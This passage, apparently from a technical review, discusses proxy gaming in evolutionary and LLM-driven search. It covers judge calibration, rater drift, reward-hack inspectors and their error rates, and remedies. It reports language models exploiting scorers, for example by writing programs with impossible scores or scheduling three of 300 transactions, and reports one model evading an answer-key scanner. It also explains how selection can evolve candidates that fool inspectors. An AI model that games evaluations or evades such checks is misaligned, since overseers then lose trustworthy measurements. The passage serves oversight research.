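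Noise can make a small gap between gains on visible and hidden tasks look like gaming. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can improve a harness, the program that gives another language model its tools and instructions. One model revises a single harness up to 20 times, so the search has no population. The model sees the results on 160 tasks, and the researchers use another 448 hidden tasks only after the last revision. In the run by Qwen3.6-27B, the score rose by 12.4 points on the visible tasks, from 33.0 to 45.4, and by 9.7 points on the hidden ones. The 2.7-point difference could mean that the model fitted its changes to the visible tasks, but much of it could be chance, because three evaluations of identical code in the same run differed by up to 2.2 points.

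A held-out metric also loses its value if people use it too often to choose between results. For example, if an operator reruns a search ten times and keeps the version with the best held-out result, that result is no longer an independent check because the operator used it to select the version.

### The trap of a restricted range

Suppose an operator compares P with people's ratings of random candidates at the start of a run and finds a correlation of 0.8. At generation 10, the operator has people rate the top nine candidates and finds a correlation of 0.48. A drop this large is what to expect even if P has not deteriorated.

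The top scorers all have similar values of P. Differences in P between them are small, while the errors in P are nearly as large as before, so the errors have more influence on the order. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For normally distributed values, a correlation of ρ in the whole population becomes

ρu/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

in the sample, where u is the standard deviation of P in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. For the top 9 per cent, u is about 0.41, and a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.48. For the top 20 per cent it becomes 0.53.

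The mistake can also hide a real decline. If the operator samples top scorers at first and random candidates later, the measured correlation can stay at 0.48 while agreement in the whole population falls from 0.8 to 0.48.

Selection can also widen the mean gap between P and H without any exploit. Suppose H has a standard deviation of 1 and P adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, which gives the same correlation of 0.8. Because of the winner's curse, the top 9 per cent by P will score about 0.8 points above their true quality, even in the first generation. Scoring these candidates with P again shows how much of the gap is luck, since only systematic error persists.

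Top scorers must therefore be compared with earlier top scorers, and random candidates with earlier random candidates. Even this is not always enough, because selection reduces variation across the whole population. If the standard deviation of H halves and the noise stays the same, the correlation in a random sample falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The typical size of the error is a better guide in this case because it stays at 0.75 points.

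### A failing score or a changed mind

People's standards change too. Suppose random candidates received an average rating of 6 at generation 0 and 5 at generation 10, while P rose steadily. The population may have got worse, or the person may have become stricter after seeing so many designs.

If the average rating falls from 6 in generation 0 to 5 in a later generation, the candidates may have become worse or the person may have become stricter. The program can check by mixing some candidates from generation 0, unlabelled, into the new display. If the old candidates average 6 again, the person's standard has held and the population has declined. If they now average 4, the person has become two points stricter, and the new candidates are one point better than the old ones by the current standard. Raters who judge each generation relative to itself, as Takagi observed, would routinely shift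 their standard in this way, and the old candidates give them a fixed point of comparison.

A few repeats are enough to detect a large shift in a person's ratings. If their ratings of the same candidate vary with a standard deviation of one point, the average change across five candidates rated twice has a standard error of about 0.6 points. This is small enough to detect a two-point shift but not a half-point one.

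The pattern of changes can be more informative than the average change. If only the old pages with a lot of empty space have lost points, the person may have grown tired of empty space or noticed that the text on those pages is hard to read. In either case, a surrogate trained on the earlier ratings predicts an opinion the person no longer holds, and the repeated ratings should replace the old ones in its training data.

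Meta faces this problem outside evolutionary search, when it uses language-model judges to assess conversations between customers and business chatbots. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company checks these judges. A human reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's label. If the two labels differ, a more experienced reviewer sees both, along with the judge's reasoning, and decides. Nobody assumes the judge is at fault, so the disagreement may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. The company also re-audits its reference labels and has had to correct some of them.

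Luo and Gao warn against treating agreement between raters as proof that they are correct. If 10 conversations in 100 contain a fault and two raters pass all 100, they agree perfectly but miss all 10 faults. Luo and Gao prefer the net detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases a judge flags minus the share of sound cases it flags. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

One group of Meta's judges had been in use for more than a year before the first such audit. The group's net detection rate for failures of the chatbot's own abilities was −0.022, no better than guessing, although measurements of its separate parts had looked acceptable. After repeated audits and revisions, the rate reached 0.55. Human reviewers working with the judges' help reached 0.61, so the human standard was also far from perfect. The improvement can't be attributed to any single change, because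 Meta was revising its guidelines, judges and reviewer training at the same time.

Later, the human reviewers' labels all matched the reference labels, so the audit no longer provided information about them. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy in that period as unmeasurable rather than perfect. A check on human judgement needs a reference that does not just repeat the labels being checked.

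### An agent that reads every candidate

A language model can monitor the generations that people cannot watch between ratings. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* presents Vesper, a system in which a coding agent writes each new candidate program. After the program is scored, a different agent reads the code and decides whether it really solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs suspected of exploiting the scoring cannot become parents.

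The researchers tested Vesper on a geometry problem in which a program must fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. When GPT-5.2-codex, the stronger of two language models, wrote the candidate programs, the inspector flagged 7.8 per cent of them in one configuration and 16.6 per cent in another. It flagged none of the candidates from the cheaper model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, which also served as the inspector.

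Without inspection, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10 billion. These could not be genuine, because the circles cannot cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The cheaper model's uninspected runs never scored above 2.636. This fits the absence of flags for that model and makes it less likely that the inspector was merely lenient towards programs from its own model.

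It is harder to tell whether inspection improved the search. The researchers claim that it helped the stronger model, but the best valid scores they report were no higher with inspection than without. In one configuration both scores were 2.63599, and in the other the best score with inspection was slightly worse, at 2.63110. The cheaper model's results were worse with inspection in both configurations. The researchers attribute this to inspection leaving less of the budget for new candidates, since every run had the same budget. With only two runs per configuration, chance could explain any of these differences.

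The researchers discarded every score above 3 to find the best valid score in the uninspected runs. A fixed limit like this takes almost no effort to apply, and it would also have kept the absurd scores out of the parent pool. Reading the code is more useful for detecting exploits with believable scores, but the experiment does not show how common those were.

The paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the inspector, so its flags do not reveal how many exploits there were. If the inspector flags a share D of the exploits and a share F of the honest candidates, the total share it flags is

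F + (D − F)p,

where p is again the share of candidates with an exploit. Suppose it flags 7.8 per cent. With D at 80 per cent and F at 5 per cent, about 4 per cent of the candidates have exploits, and most of the flags are false alarms. With D at 50 per cent and no false alarms, about 16 per cent have exploits, and half of them have passed.

### How good an inspector has to be

An inspector doesn't have to catch every copy of an exploit to stop it from spreading. With tournaments of two, the first carrier leaves about two copies on average. If the inspector catches each copy independently with probability D, an average of about 2(1 − D) remain eligible as parents. The exploit dies out if this number is below 1, so D must exceed 50 per cent. If the program keeps the top 20 per cent of candidates, a carrier leaves five copies and D must exceed 80 per cent.

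An inspector that misreads one copy of a program will probably misread the others, because their code is nearly the same, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. An average detection rate of 80 per cent doesn't show whether the inspector catches each exploit four times in five, or always catches four exploits out of five and never catches the fifth. In the first case each exploit barely survives, but in the second the missed exploit spreads unhindered.

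Random false alarms hardly slow a search that produces thousands of candidates, even if they remove one legitimate candidate in 20. False alarms do more damage if the inspector tends to flag unusual code, because it may then reject the most original improvements.

### Auditing the whole record

The finished program does not always show how the search arrived at it, since an answer the model copied may look just like one it worked out. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected the trajectories of their runs, the complete records of what each model did.

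The model that revises the harness can see the correct answers to the visible tasks because it needs them to diagnose failures. It could pass these answers to the model that does the tasks, which could also look for published answers on the web. The researchers prevented the first model from passing on answers by running the two in separate environments. They could not ban web access because some tasks consist of searching the web. Instead, a scanner checks whatever the web and command-line tools return for known signs of answer keys and test data. An attempt scores zero if a match is confirmed, but an unsuccessful search for answers carries no penalty.

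A scanner that looks for known patterns can miss material that a model has paraphrased or encoded. A language-model agent therefore also reads the complete trajectory of every run, checking for protected information, searches for the test's own materials, and attempts at concealment. One of the nine models tested, MiniMax M3, evaded the scanner but was caught by this audit. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result.

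Huang and colleagues give no error rates for either check. The conclusion that the other eight models did not evade the scanner comes from the audit itself, and a model that fooled both checks would look the same as an honest one. Still, the case is direct evidence that an optimising language model can evade a fixed list of patterns, and that a broader reading of the record can sometimes reveal the evasion.

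### Measured error rates

Other researchers have compared automated inspectors with human labels, though not inside an evolutionary search. Gabor and colleagues asked several language models to read the agents' solutions to the contest problems. GPT-5 flagged 1 per cent of the honest solutions and missed two of the 12 exploits (16.7 per cent). With so few exploits, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent. Both misses came from one problem with a faulty test, where it was debatable what counted as cheating. The researchers reviewed all the flagged solutions but only some of the others, so they may have overlooked further misses. They also cite a check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found the same miss rate and a 4.6 per cent false-alarm rate on more complex tasks.

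Longer records are much harder to judge. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collected 456 agent runs that people had examined for reward hacking. A detector that read only the agent's transcript missed 65 per cent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. Its net detection rate, the share of exploits caught minus the share of honest runs flagged, was about −0.28, so reversing its verdicts would have worked better. The researchers' own system, which also uses records from the computers that host the run, such as what information reached the scoring program, was right 96 per cent of the time. They tested it on a collection they had built themselves, so others may not get such a high figure. Still, the contrast suggests that access to the right evidence can matter more than careful reading.

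| Inspector | What it reads | Exploits missed | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judge (Gabor and colleagues) | Final program | 16.7% | 1% |
| Transcript-only detector (Zheng and colleagues) | Agent's transcript | 65% | 62.5% |
| Vesper's inspector | Candidate's code | Not reported | Not reported |
| Evo-Bench's audit | Full record of the run | Not reported | Not reported |

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 were an exploit, a run of 20,000 candidates would contain 20 exploits. Based on the GPT-5 judge's figures, it would flag about 17 of them, along with about 200 legitimate candidates. A person would have to review more than 200 flagged programs to confirm the 17, which is possible in a long search but too much for someone willing to make only 20 choices.

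Inspectors detect proxy gaming better when they can compare candidates. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested six language models on 517 artificial records of coding sessions, which software engineers had checked. Of these records, 268 contained an exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged each record alone and 63 per cent when it judged them in groups.

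This score, which the paper calls a detection rate, is an F1 score averaged over the honest and dishonest records. It combines missed exploits and false alarms into one number, so 63 per cent does not mean that the model found 63 per cent of the exploits. On the whole collection, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33 per cent, so 45 per cent is a poor result. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged records one at a time, it flagged no honest records but missed most of the exploits. Its score rose by 34 points when it was given records in groups of ten.

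The models were better at identifying exploits visible in the code itself, such as altered tests, than exploits that depended on the purpose of the task. They also gave too much weight to what people and agents in the record said. If the user had accepted the result, or the agent had openly admitted that its code was inefficient, the models often concluded that nothing was wrong. A candidate program can also contain comments of this kind, and selection will favour them if they help the program pass.

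Groups worked best when most of the records in them were honest. In an evolving population, this stops being the case once an exploit has taken over, because an inspector who sees ten candidates with the same exploit has no honest candidate to compare them with. The operator could add candidates from earlier generations to each group to provide that comparison, although nobody appears to have tested this.

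### Recalibrating a judge when agreement falls

Detection is only useful if it leads to a response, such as revising the judge whenever its agreement with people falls. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, study this approach for language-model judges of customer-service chatbots. They use the term judge drift to mean that a change in the cases being judged has made an unchanged judge agree less with the people whose standards it is supposed to apply. A population that evolves away from its starting point could cause the same loss of agreement.

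PromptOps is not an evolutionary system of the kind in which a judge selects parents. Some of its methods for rewriting the judge's instructions do use evolutionary search, but the conversations come from a fixed collection and do not adapt to the judge. It processes them one at a time, compares the judge's score with the average human score on a scale from 1 to 5, and revises the instructions when a trigger fires. The researchers compared two triggers:

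- A fixed schedule revises the instructions after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 conversations.
- An error trigger averages the judge's error over the last 20 or 50 conversations and revises the instructions if it reaches a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 points. It then waits for a full new set of ratings before it can fire again.

Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of conversations after number 214, between two scheduled revisions of the judge's scoring rules. With one method of rewriting those rules, the judge's typical error was 0.37 points just before the change, less than half that of a judge with the original instructions. Just after the change, it was 0.66 points, about 12 per cent higher than the original judge's. The researchers suggest that the revisions had adapted the judge too closely to the earlier conversations, but they did not establish this as the cause.

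The most responsive trigger, with a window of 20 conversations and a threshold of 0.4, gave the lowest error over the whole run. With one rewriting method, its error was 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 for the fixed schedule. With another, it was 0.49 compared with 0.59. The least responsive trigger did slightly worse than the schedule with one method and better with the other. Responding quickly takes more work because it involves more revisions. A threshold of 0.4 is also close to the judge's ordinary error before the change, so chance probably triggered some of the revisions.

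These results assume that people rate every conversation immediately, which does not happen under sparse oversight. With nine ratings every ten generations, a window of 20 ratings would not fill until the third audit, 20 generations after the first. An exploit that takes over the population in nine generations would have done so long before then. Evolutionary search needs a shorter window, but averaging only nine errors makes a false alarm more likely. Unlike the evolution control rule that adds ratings after large errors, this trigger changes the judge itself, and a population can then start to exploit the new version.

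### When selection acts on the inspector

A serious objection to all automated inspection is that an inspector that decides which candidates may reproduce becomes part of the proxy score. Selection then favours any candidate with both a high P and a clean report, including those that use exploits the inspector does not recognise. The same process defeated the retrained painting critics and left the AlphaEvolve critique agent's list of known exploits incomplete.

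A detection rate measured on a standard collection of exploits will be too optimistic for a population that has evolved under the inspector, because the exploits it misses are more likely to survive. Suppose ten versions of an exploit arise and the inspector recognises nine. Its detection rate is 90 per cent at first, but the tenth version has no competition from the other nine and can take over. Some generations later, the inspector misses every exploit in the population. A falling number of flags is therefore ambiguous, since it may mean that exploits have become rarer or that the remaining ones are harder to recognise.

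Inspection is still useful despite this objection, because an exploit that has to pass two different checks usually needs more changes than one that has to pass only one, and may take longer to arise. How much longer depends on how different the checks are. If the same language model scores the candidates and inspects them, a text that wrongly gets a high score may well pass inspection too. An inspector that uses other evidence, such as the computer records that Zheng and colleagues used, is less likely to share the proxy score's errors.

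Selection favors candidates that fool an inspector only if the inspector's verdicts affect which candidates reproduce. Vesper's verdicts do, so the inspector can stop an exploit, but candidates can also evolve to fool it. An audit that the operator reads only after the run avoids this selection pressure but can't stop an exploit during the run. An operator can use both, with one inspector that bars suspect candidates from reproducing and a different one whose reports never reach the search. Growing disagreement between the two would suggest that the population has evolved to pass the first.

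Both inspectors still need occasional comparison with human judgement. Meta tests its human reviewers by putting unannounced cases with known answers into their work, and an operator could test an inspector with known exploits. This measures how well the inspector detects exploits that somebody has already thought of. To find others, people also have to examine candidates that the inspector has passed. If a person examines 29 of these at random, would recognise any exploit among them, and finds none, it is unlikely that more than about 10 per cent of the passed candidates have one. A person who can rate only nine candidates per audit would need four audits to see that many, and the population may have changed by then.

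## How proxy gaming can be limited

An operator who has found an exploit, or expects one, can change the score, the way the program chooses parents, or the population. These changes require different amounts of human effort and work against different kinds of error. For example, a remedy for scores that are high by chance does little about an error that parents pass on to their offspring.

### Retraining the score

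People can improve a learned score by rating some of the current candidates and retraining the model with these ratings added. This corrects the model for candidates like the current ones, but not necessarily for those that evolve later. When Machado and colleagues retrained their painting critic, evolution exploited a new kind of image in each round.

Retraining can also replace one error with another, because new ratings help only if the model can represent the pattern they form. In the page-layout example, ratings of crowded pages produced the score P = 4x + 1/3, which drove the amount of empty space x to its maximum of 6. If the person now rates an empty page 0 and the program fits a new straight line to all four ratings, the line is roughly P = 4.1 − 0.4x. The highest score then goes to the most crowded page, which people also rate 0, so the population moves from x = 6 to x = 0, passing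 the best layouts at x = 3. A parabola would fit all four ratings and peak at x = 3.

After each retraining, the program should rescore every stored candidate, because scores from the old and new models are not comparable. It should also keep some rejected candidates in the training data. A model trained only on recent ratings can lack examples of an earlier exploit being rejected, and may then start giving that exploit high scores again.

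### Predictors that evolve with the candidates

In *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*, Schmidt and Lipson (2008) used a second evolutionary search for retraining. A population of candidates evolves alongside a population of fitness predictors, which estimate the candidates' fitness. In *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors*, the same researchers explain that a predictor does well if it tells good candidates from bad ones with little computation.

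Co-evolved predictors have been tested on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Checking a formula against every data point takes time, so a predictor might use only a few. Drahosova, Sekanina and Wiglasz, who worked on such predictors, stress that the choice of points often decides whether an evolved formula holds for the rest of the data. Suppose the true relation is y = x and a predictor checks only x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = x + sin(πx) is exactly right at all four points but wrong by 1 at x = 0.5. Once such formulas spread, a predictor that includes x = 0.5 separates good candidates from bad ones better than its rivals, so it leaves more offspring and the score changes in response to the exploit.

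Schmidt and Lipson set out to save computation, not to test resistance to gaming. They report that searches using co-evolved predictors also found solutions more reliably and reduced bloat, the growth of formulas without a matching benefit. Their method depends on knowing which candidates are really good. In symbolic regression, this can be checked against the full data set at any time, but under sparse oversight a person has to judge it.

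A few human choices are not enough to test many predictors reliably. If a person picks the best of nine candidates, a predictor unrelated to that person's taste will rank the same candidate first about one time in nine. Among 100 such predictors, about 11 would match the person's choice by chance. Checking them against three separate picks would eliminate nearly all of them, but that takes three displays, and the population will have evolved in the meantime.

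### Evaluators that adapt without new ratings

An evaluator that updates itself would need less human input. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey attempts at this in language model training, including systems in which one model writes answers, judges them and learns from its own judgements. They warn that without outside grounding, the evaluator and the model being trained can settle on the same shortcuts. One system they cite, URPO, often failed to develop a reliable evaluator from its own signals alone, and they conclude that human preference data remains necessary.

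If an evaluator overrates long texts by one point, it also overrates the new long texts that it labels for its own training, so the updated evaluator learns the same error from more examples.

Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about adversarial methods, such as APO, in which the evaluator and the language model are trained against each other so that the evaluator adapts to the model's latest outputs. These methods don't need fresh human labels at every step, but they rely on some other basis for assuming that the new outputs are worse than the old ones. Machado and colleagues made a similar assumption about everything their program produced, and their critic rejected most of the images that people had bred and liked. In a search for good designs, an evaluator that treats every new candidate as bad will penalise real improvements.

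### Penalising uncertainty

If new ratings are not available, the program can at least be more cautious about candidates unlike those that people have rated. One method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Where the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The program can then rank candidates by a lower confidence bound,

m(x) − k × s(x),

where m(x) is the average prediction for candidate x, s(x) is the standard deviation of the predictions, and k sets the degree of caution. A simpler rule is to rank each candidate by its lowest prediction.

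Three models could explain the ratings of crowded pages, which are 0, 5 and 8 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The straight line 4x + 1/3 comes close to all three ratings. The parabola 6x − x² and the curve 12.5 × (1 − 0.6^x), which levels off, match them exactly.

| Empty space x | Line | Levelling curve | Parabola | Average | Lower bound (k = 1) | Lowest | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
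| 3 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 12.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

Averaging the models is not enough, because the average is highest for a nearly empty page. Both cautious rules select x = 3, the layout that people like best, without any new ratings.

This works because one of the three models happens to be right. Without the parabola, the lowest prediction keeps rising up to x = 6, and the program again favours an empty page. Models trained on the same ratings often share such errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against three networks, and in many classes the images reached an average confidence of at least 90 per cent. An average that high requires each network to be at least 70 per cent confident, so ranking by the least confident network would also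 have given these images high scores.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, discussed below, also suggests ensembles as a defence because different language models may have different blind spots, but it does not test the idea. Wang and colleagues describe a variant called ADVPO that needs only one reward model because it estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activity.

The penalty for uncertainty also slows discovery, because the models' scores are as uncertain for a new and better design as for an exploit, and the penalty holds both back. The program can recover some of the loss by having people rate the promising candidates whose scores are least certain.

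### A judge fixed before the search

Retraining the judge during a search requires people to be available throughout. An operator can instead collect all the labels beforehand, build the best possible judge and leave it unchanged. This keeps scores comparable across generations, but any error left in the judge also remains, so selection can exploit it for the whole run.

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, tested a judge of this kind on simulated online shopping. The candidates were agent programs, code that tells a language model how to search for a product and buy it. The simulated shop awarded each purchase a true reward between 0 and 1, which takes the place of human judgement here. The experiment had four steps:

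1. The researchers collected records of clothes shopping with known rewards, 500 for training and 300 for validation.
2. A language model rewrote the judge's code and instructions over 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to the true rewards.
3. The researchers froze the version with the lowest validation error.
4. A language model then rewrote an agent program over 40 rounds, using 500 shopping tasks for other products. The judge scored each version and described its faults, and a new version replaced the current best only if its score was higher.

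They compared this evolved judge with a fixed rubric and with a search in which the model that wrote the programs also scored them. The table gives averages over five runs that started from an unevolved program with a true reward of about 0.31.

| Source of the scores | Score of the chosen program | Its true reward | True reward on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-writing model | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
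| Fixed rubric | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Evolved judge | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The program-writing model overrated its chosen program by 0.17, while the rubric underrated its choice by 0.13. The evolved judge was within 0.03 on average and produced the best programs. Most of its advantage arose before the final choice, because better scores and comments led to better programs. Teng and colleagues calculate that a perfect final choice among the programs evolved under the rubric would have closed only about a tenth of the gap with the evolved judge.

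The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the search began with a program already optimised for clothes, the evolved judge led by only 0.70 to 0.66. In a separate series with the same tasks and number of rounds, searches guided by an evolved judge reached 0.70 starting from an unevolved program, about the same as with the rubric in the main experiment.

Some results also suggest how selection could exploit the frozen judge. Its average error was 0.117 on clothes-shopping records not used to develop it. On the new products, the error was 0.168 for programs bred under the rubric and 0.184 for programs bred under the judge. Selection for the judge's mistakes could explain the higher error on the judge-bred programs, though the two sets of programs also differed in other ways. In a related test, the judge gave complete failures an average score of 0.30 to 0.40, compared with 0.15 from the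 rubric. Only 15 to 22 of every 500 attempts were complete failures, but selection favours overrated candidates. Each run produced only 40 new programs, and a run of 20,000 would offer many more chances to find overrated ones.

Both judges in this comparison were frozen, so the experiment shows the value of a better judge but not whether freezing a judge works better than updating it. The method also needs many labels. If people had supplied the 800 labels used to train and validate the judge, they would have rated more than four times the 180 candidates in 20 rounds of nine.

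### More parents, smaller steps and earlier stopping

An operator who cannot improve the score can weaken selection by keeping more parents. This helps against lucky scores when selection is stronger than the critical value found by Talyigás and colleagues, and it slows the spread of an exploit, but it doesn't remove an inherited error. In the example of the flattering texts, weaker selection only postpones the peak in human judgement. The delay is still useful if the rating interval stays the same, because less has gone wrong by the time people rate the texts again.

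Another option is to limit how far the population can move between ratings. Wang and colleagues review methods from reinforcement learning that keep a model close to its starting point, or within the region that the evaluator's training data cover. An evolutionary search could similarly reject any candidate too far from everything people have rated. If people have rated layouts up to x = 2 and the limit is one unit, the population can reach only x = 3 before the next rating. The drawback is that large improvements take several rounds of rating.

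Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but it is hard to know when to stop. Mean human judgement of the flattering texts peaks near generation 6 and falls by 1.1 points between generations 5 and 10. If a person rates nine random texts from each of those two generations, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the person may well miss the decline. The average proxy gap grows by about 9 points over the same period, with a standard error of about 1.4, which is easy to detect but does not show when quality peaked.

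The program can save the population every few generations. When the gap between proxy scores and human ratings has clearly grown, the operator stops the search and asks the person to rate samples from several saved generations. Nine texts from each of generations 0, 5, 10 and 15 take 36 ratings. That is enough to see that generation 5 is better than generations 0 and 15, even if generations 5 and 10 are hard to tell apart.

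### Preserving diversity

A varied population is less likely to depend entirely on one exploit. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that create a picture or video by removing random noise in steps. Its method, EvoSearch, treats the starting noise and some partly finished states as genotypes. It scores the finished results with a reward model, chooses parents by tournament, keeps a few of the best unchanged and adds noise to the others.

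On ten prompts, with ten images for each, EvoSearch had a higher average reward (0.18) than best-of-n sampling (0.16) and particle sampling (0.13), which copies promising unfinished images and drops the rest. EvoSearch also had the highest diversity, at 1.34, compared with 0.62 for best-of-n and 0.94 for particle sampling.

He and colleagues checked for gaming by guiding the image search with one score, ClipScore, and measuring the results with others. EvoSearch generally did better than the alternatives on these held-out measures too. On an aesthetic score that does not align well with ClipScore, its results got worse, but less than those of particle sampling.

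The video results are mixed as well. With the smaller of two video models, the average of six held-out measures rose from 46.6 to 48.7, but the score for realistic physics fell from 64.4 to 57.5. Composition accounts for the whole increase, since the average of the other five measures fell slightly. With the larger model, EvoSearch raised the average from 47.6 to 49.5, while both alternatives lowered it.

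Human annotators preferred EvoSearch's videos to those from the competing search methods. This is encouraging, but comparing the methods with each other does not show how much any of them exploited the reward model. He et al. credit diversity with reducing reward hacking, but the methods also differ in how they create new candidates, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Archives judged by language models and people

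*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) allows a closer look at gaming because people rated the results. It used a MAP-Elites archive to evolve short texts, such as opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote new texts from examples in the archive. Another estimated their quality and assigned them to cells, for instance by how tragic or happy their endings were. People then rated texts from the archive and from simpler methods on a 1-to-5 scale, without knowing which method had produced each text.

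The archive's texts averaged a rating of 3.90, compared with 3.53 for a search that selected on quality alone. But texts from a fixed prompt, without any evolution, averaged 4.13. For every method, people saw only the texts that the language model had scored highest in their cells, so even the fixed prompt's texts had gone through one round of selection. Each average covers only 15 texts, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

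Human ratings generally rose with the language model's quality score, but the relationship disappeared among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1, which are the texts that selection favours. The researchers suspect reward hacking, in which some phrases raised the score without improving the text.

A cruder quality score gave worse results. In one set of runs, the program scored each text by its similarity to a description of the task, using embeddings (numerical representations of text). The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the description. With the standard settings, people rated these texts 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from runs where a language model judged quality.

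Searches that began with three handwritten examples also did better, producing texts with an average rating of 3.9, compared with 2.2 for searches without them. The researchers again suspect that gaming explains the difference, because searches without examples could move towards odd texts that the judge overrated. Writing three good examples takes much less human work than rating hundreds of candidates.

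People can also help define diversity. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) learns from human answers which differences between candidates matter, and a MAP-Elites search can use these to organise its archive. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) found that searches went better when the learned measure of diversity predicted people's judgements more accurately on held-out examples. An operator can therefore use this accuracy to estimate, before a search, whether the feedback is sufficient.

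Feedback about diversity does not correct errors in the quality score. An exploit that works for both happy and tragic stories can still fill every cell of the archive. In Rainbow Teaming, for example, overrated prompts filled the archive until the paper switched to a judge that compares candidates.

### Sampling without inheritance

An operator could also ask a language model for many independent candidates instead of evolving them. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that this often works nearly as well for the same amount of computing, which they measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five programming and mathematical tasks. An evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because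 its prompt included earlier programs. For the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5 per cent higher in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23 to 28 per cent higher.

These margins depend on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's scores on three of the tasks were 30 per cent higher on average. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving. None of the tasks used human judgement as the standard.

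Inheritance has an important effect on gaming that the cost comparison doesn't capture. Suppose a language model writes an exploit once in every 1,000 attempts. Among 8,000 programs written independently, about eight will contain the exploit. Even if those eight score highest, a person who rejects them will next reach the best program without the exploit. In an evolving population, later programs can inherit the exploit from the first one that contains it.

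Oved and colleagues found that, in a task that asks for a schedule of 300 transactions, some evolved programs got about five times the baseline score by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, as did over a third of all candidates. After the researchers disqualified such programs, the lead of that run's search method over independent sampling fell from 406 per cent to 2 per cent. They do not report how often independent samples contained exploits, so the claim that sampling produces fewer of them is an inference.

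### Repairing the score is not enough

Correcting the score after people reject a candidate for an exploit may have no immediate effect if the exploit has already spread. Suppose every page in the population has its text squeezed into a corner, and the corrected score takes five points off each page. Their order stays the same, so the program chooses the same parents as before. The correction starts to matter only when mutation or crossover produces a page without the exploit. That page has a five-point advantage and can spread through the population, but if several changes must occur together to produce it, it may not appear for a very long time.

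Stored scores can also block recovery. In the transaction task, the exploit scored 21,277, while the best legitimate programs reached about 4,400. If the operator corrects the evaluator but leaves old scores in the archive, no legitimate program can displace the exploit. The search therefore has to rescore its entire archive after every repair to the evaluator.

### Removing a lineage

An operator can also remove the exploit's descendants. This requires a record of each candidate's parents, and the procedure could run as follows:

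1. Starting from the rejected candidate, find the earliest ancestor with the exploit. If descendants keep the exploit once they have it, checking the middle of the line each time halves the number of possibilities. Ten ancestors need at most four checks, and 200 need at most eight.
2. Remove that ancestor and its descendants. Crossover may have produced some descendants without the exploit, and an automatic test for it can save them.
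3. Fill the empty places with offspring of the remaining candidates.

In a search driven by a language model, every program in a prompt counts as a parent, because the model can copy an exploit from any of them.

The earlier exploits are removed, the more candidates remain. In the earlier takeover example, removing all carriers would leave 72 of 100 candidates after five generations, 28 after seven and one after nine. Vesper acts as early as possible by barring suspect programs from reproducing. Oved and colleagues removed exploits only after the runs had ended, and had to discard three of the 120 runs on the transaction task because the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive.

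Their audit suggests a way to check programs earlier with little human effort. They examined a program only if it would have become the best valid one so far, which took about six checks per run instead of 200. A person could do the same during a search, approving each new best program before it reproduces. This would miss exploits that never reach the top, but it would also skip most candidates that do little harm.

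### Returning to a saved population

If the exploit has taken over, the operator can go back to a saved population that people rated well. This loses the generations since the save but restores features that have died out. The saved population may already contain a few candidates with the exploit, since a check of nine random candidates would miss an exploit with a 4 per cent share about 69 per cent of the time. These carriers have no advantage and do little harm if the score has been repaired, but with the old score they would take over again within about seven generations.

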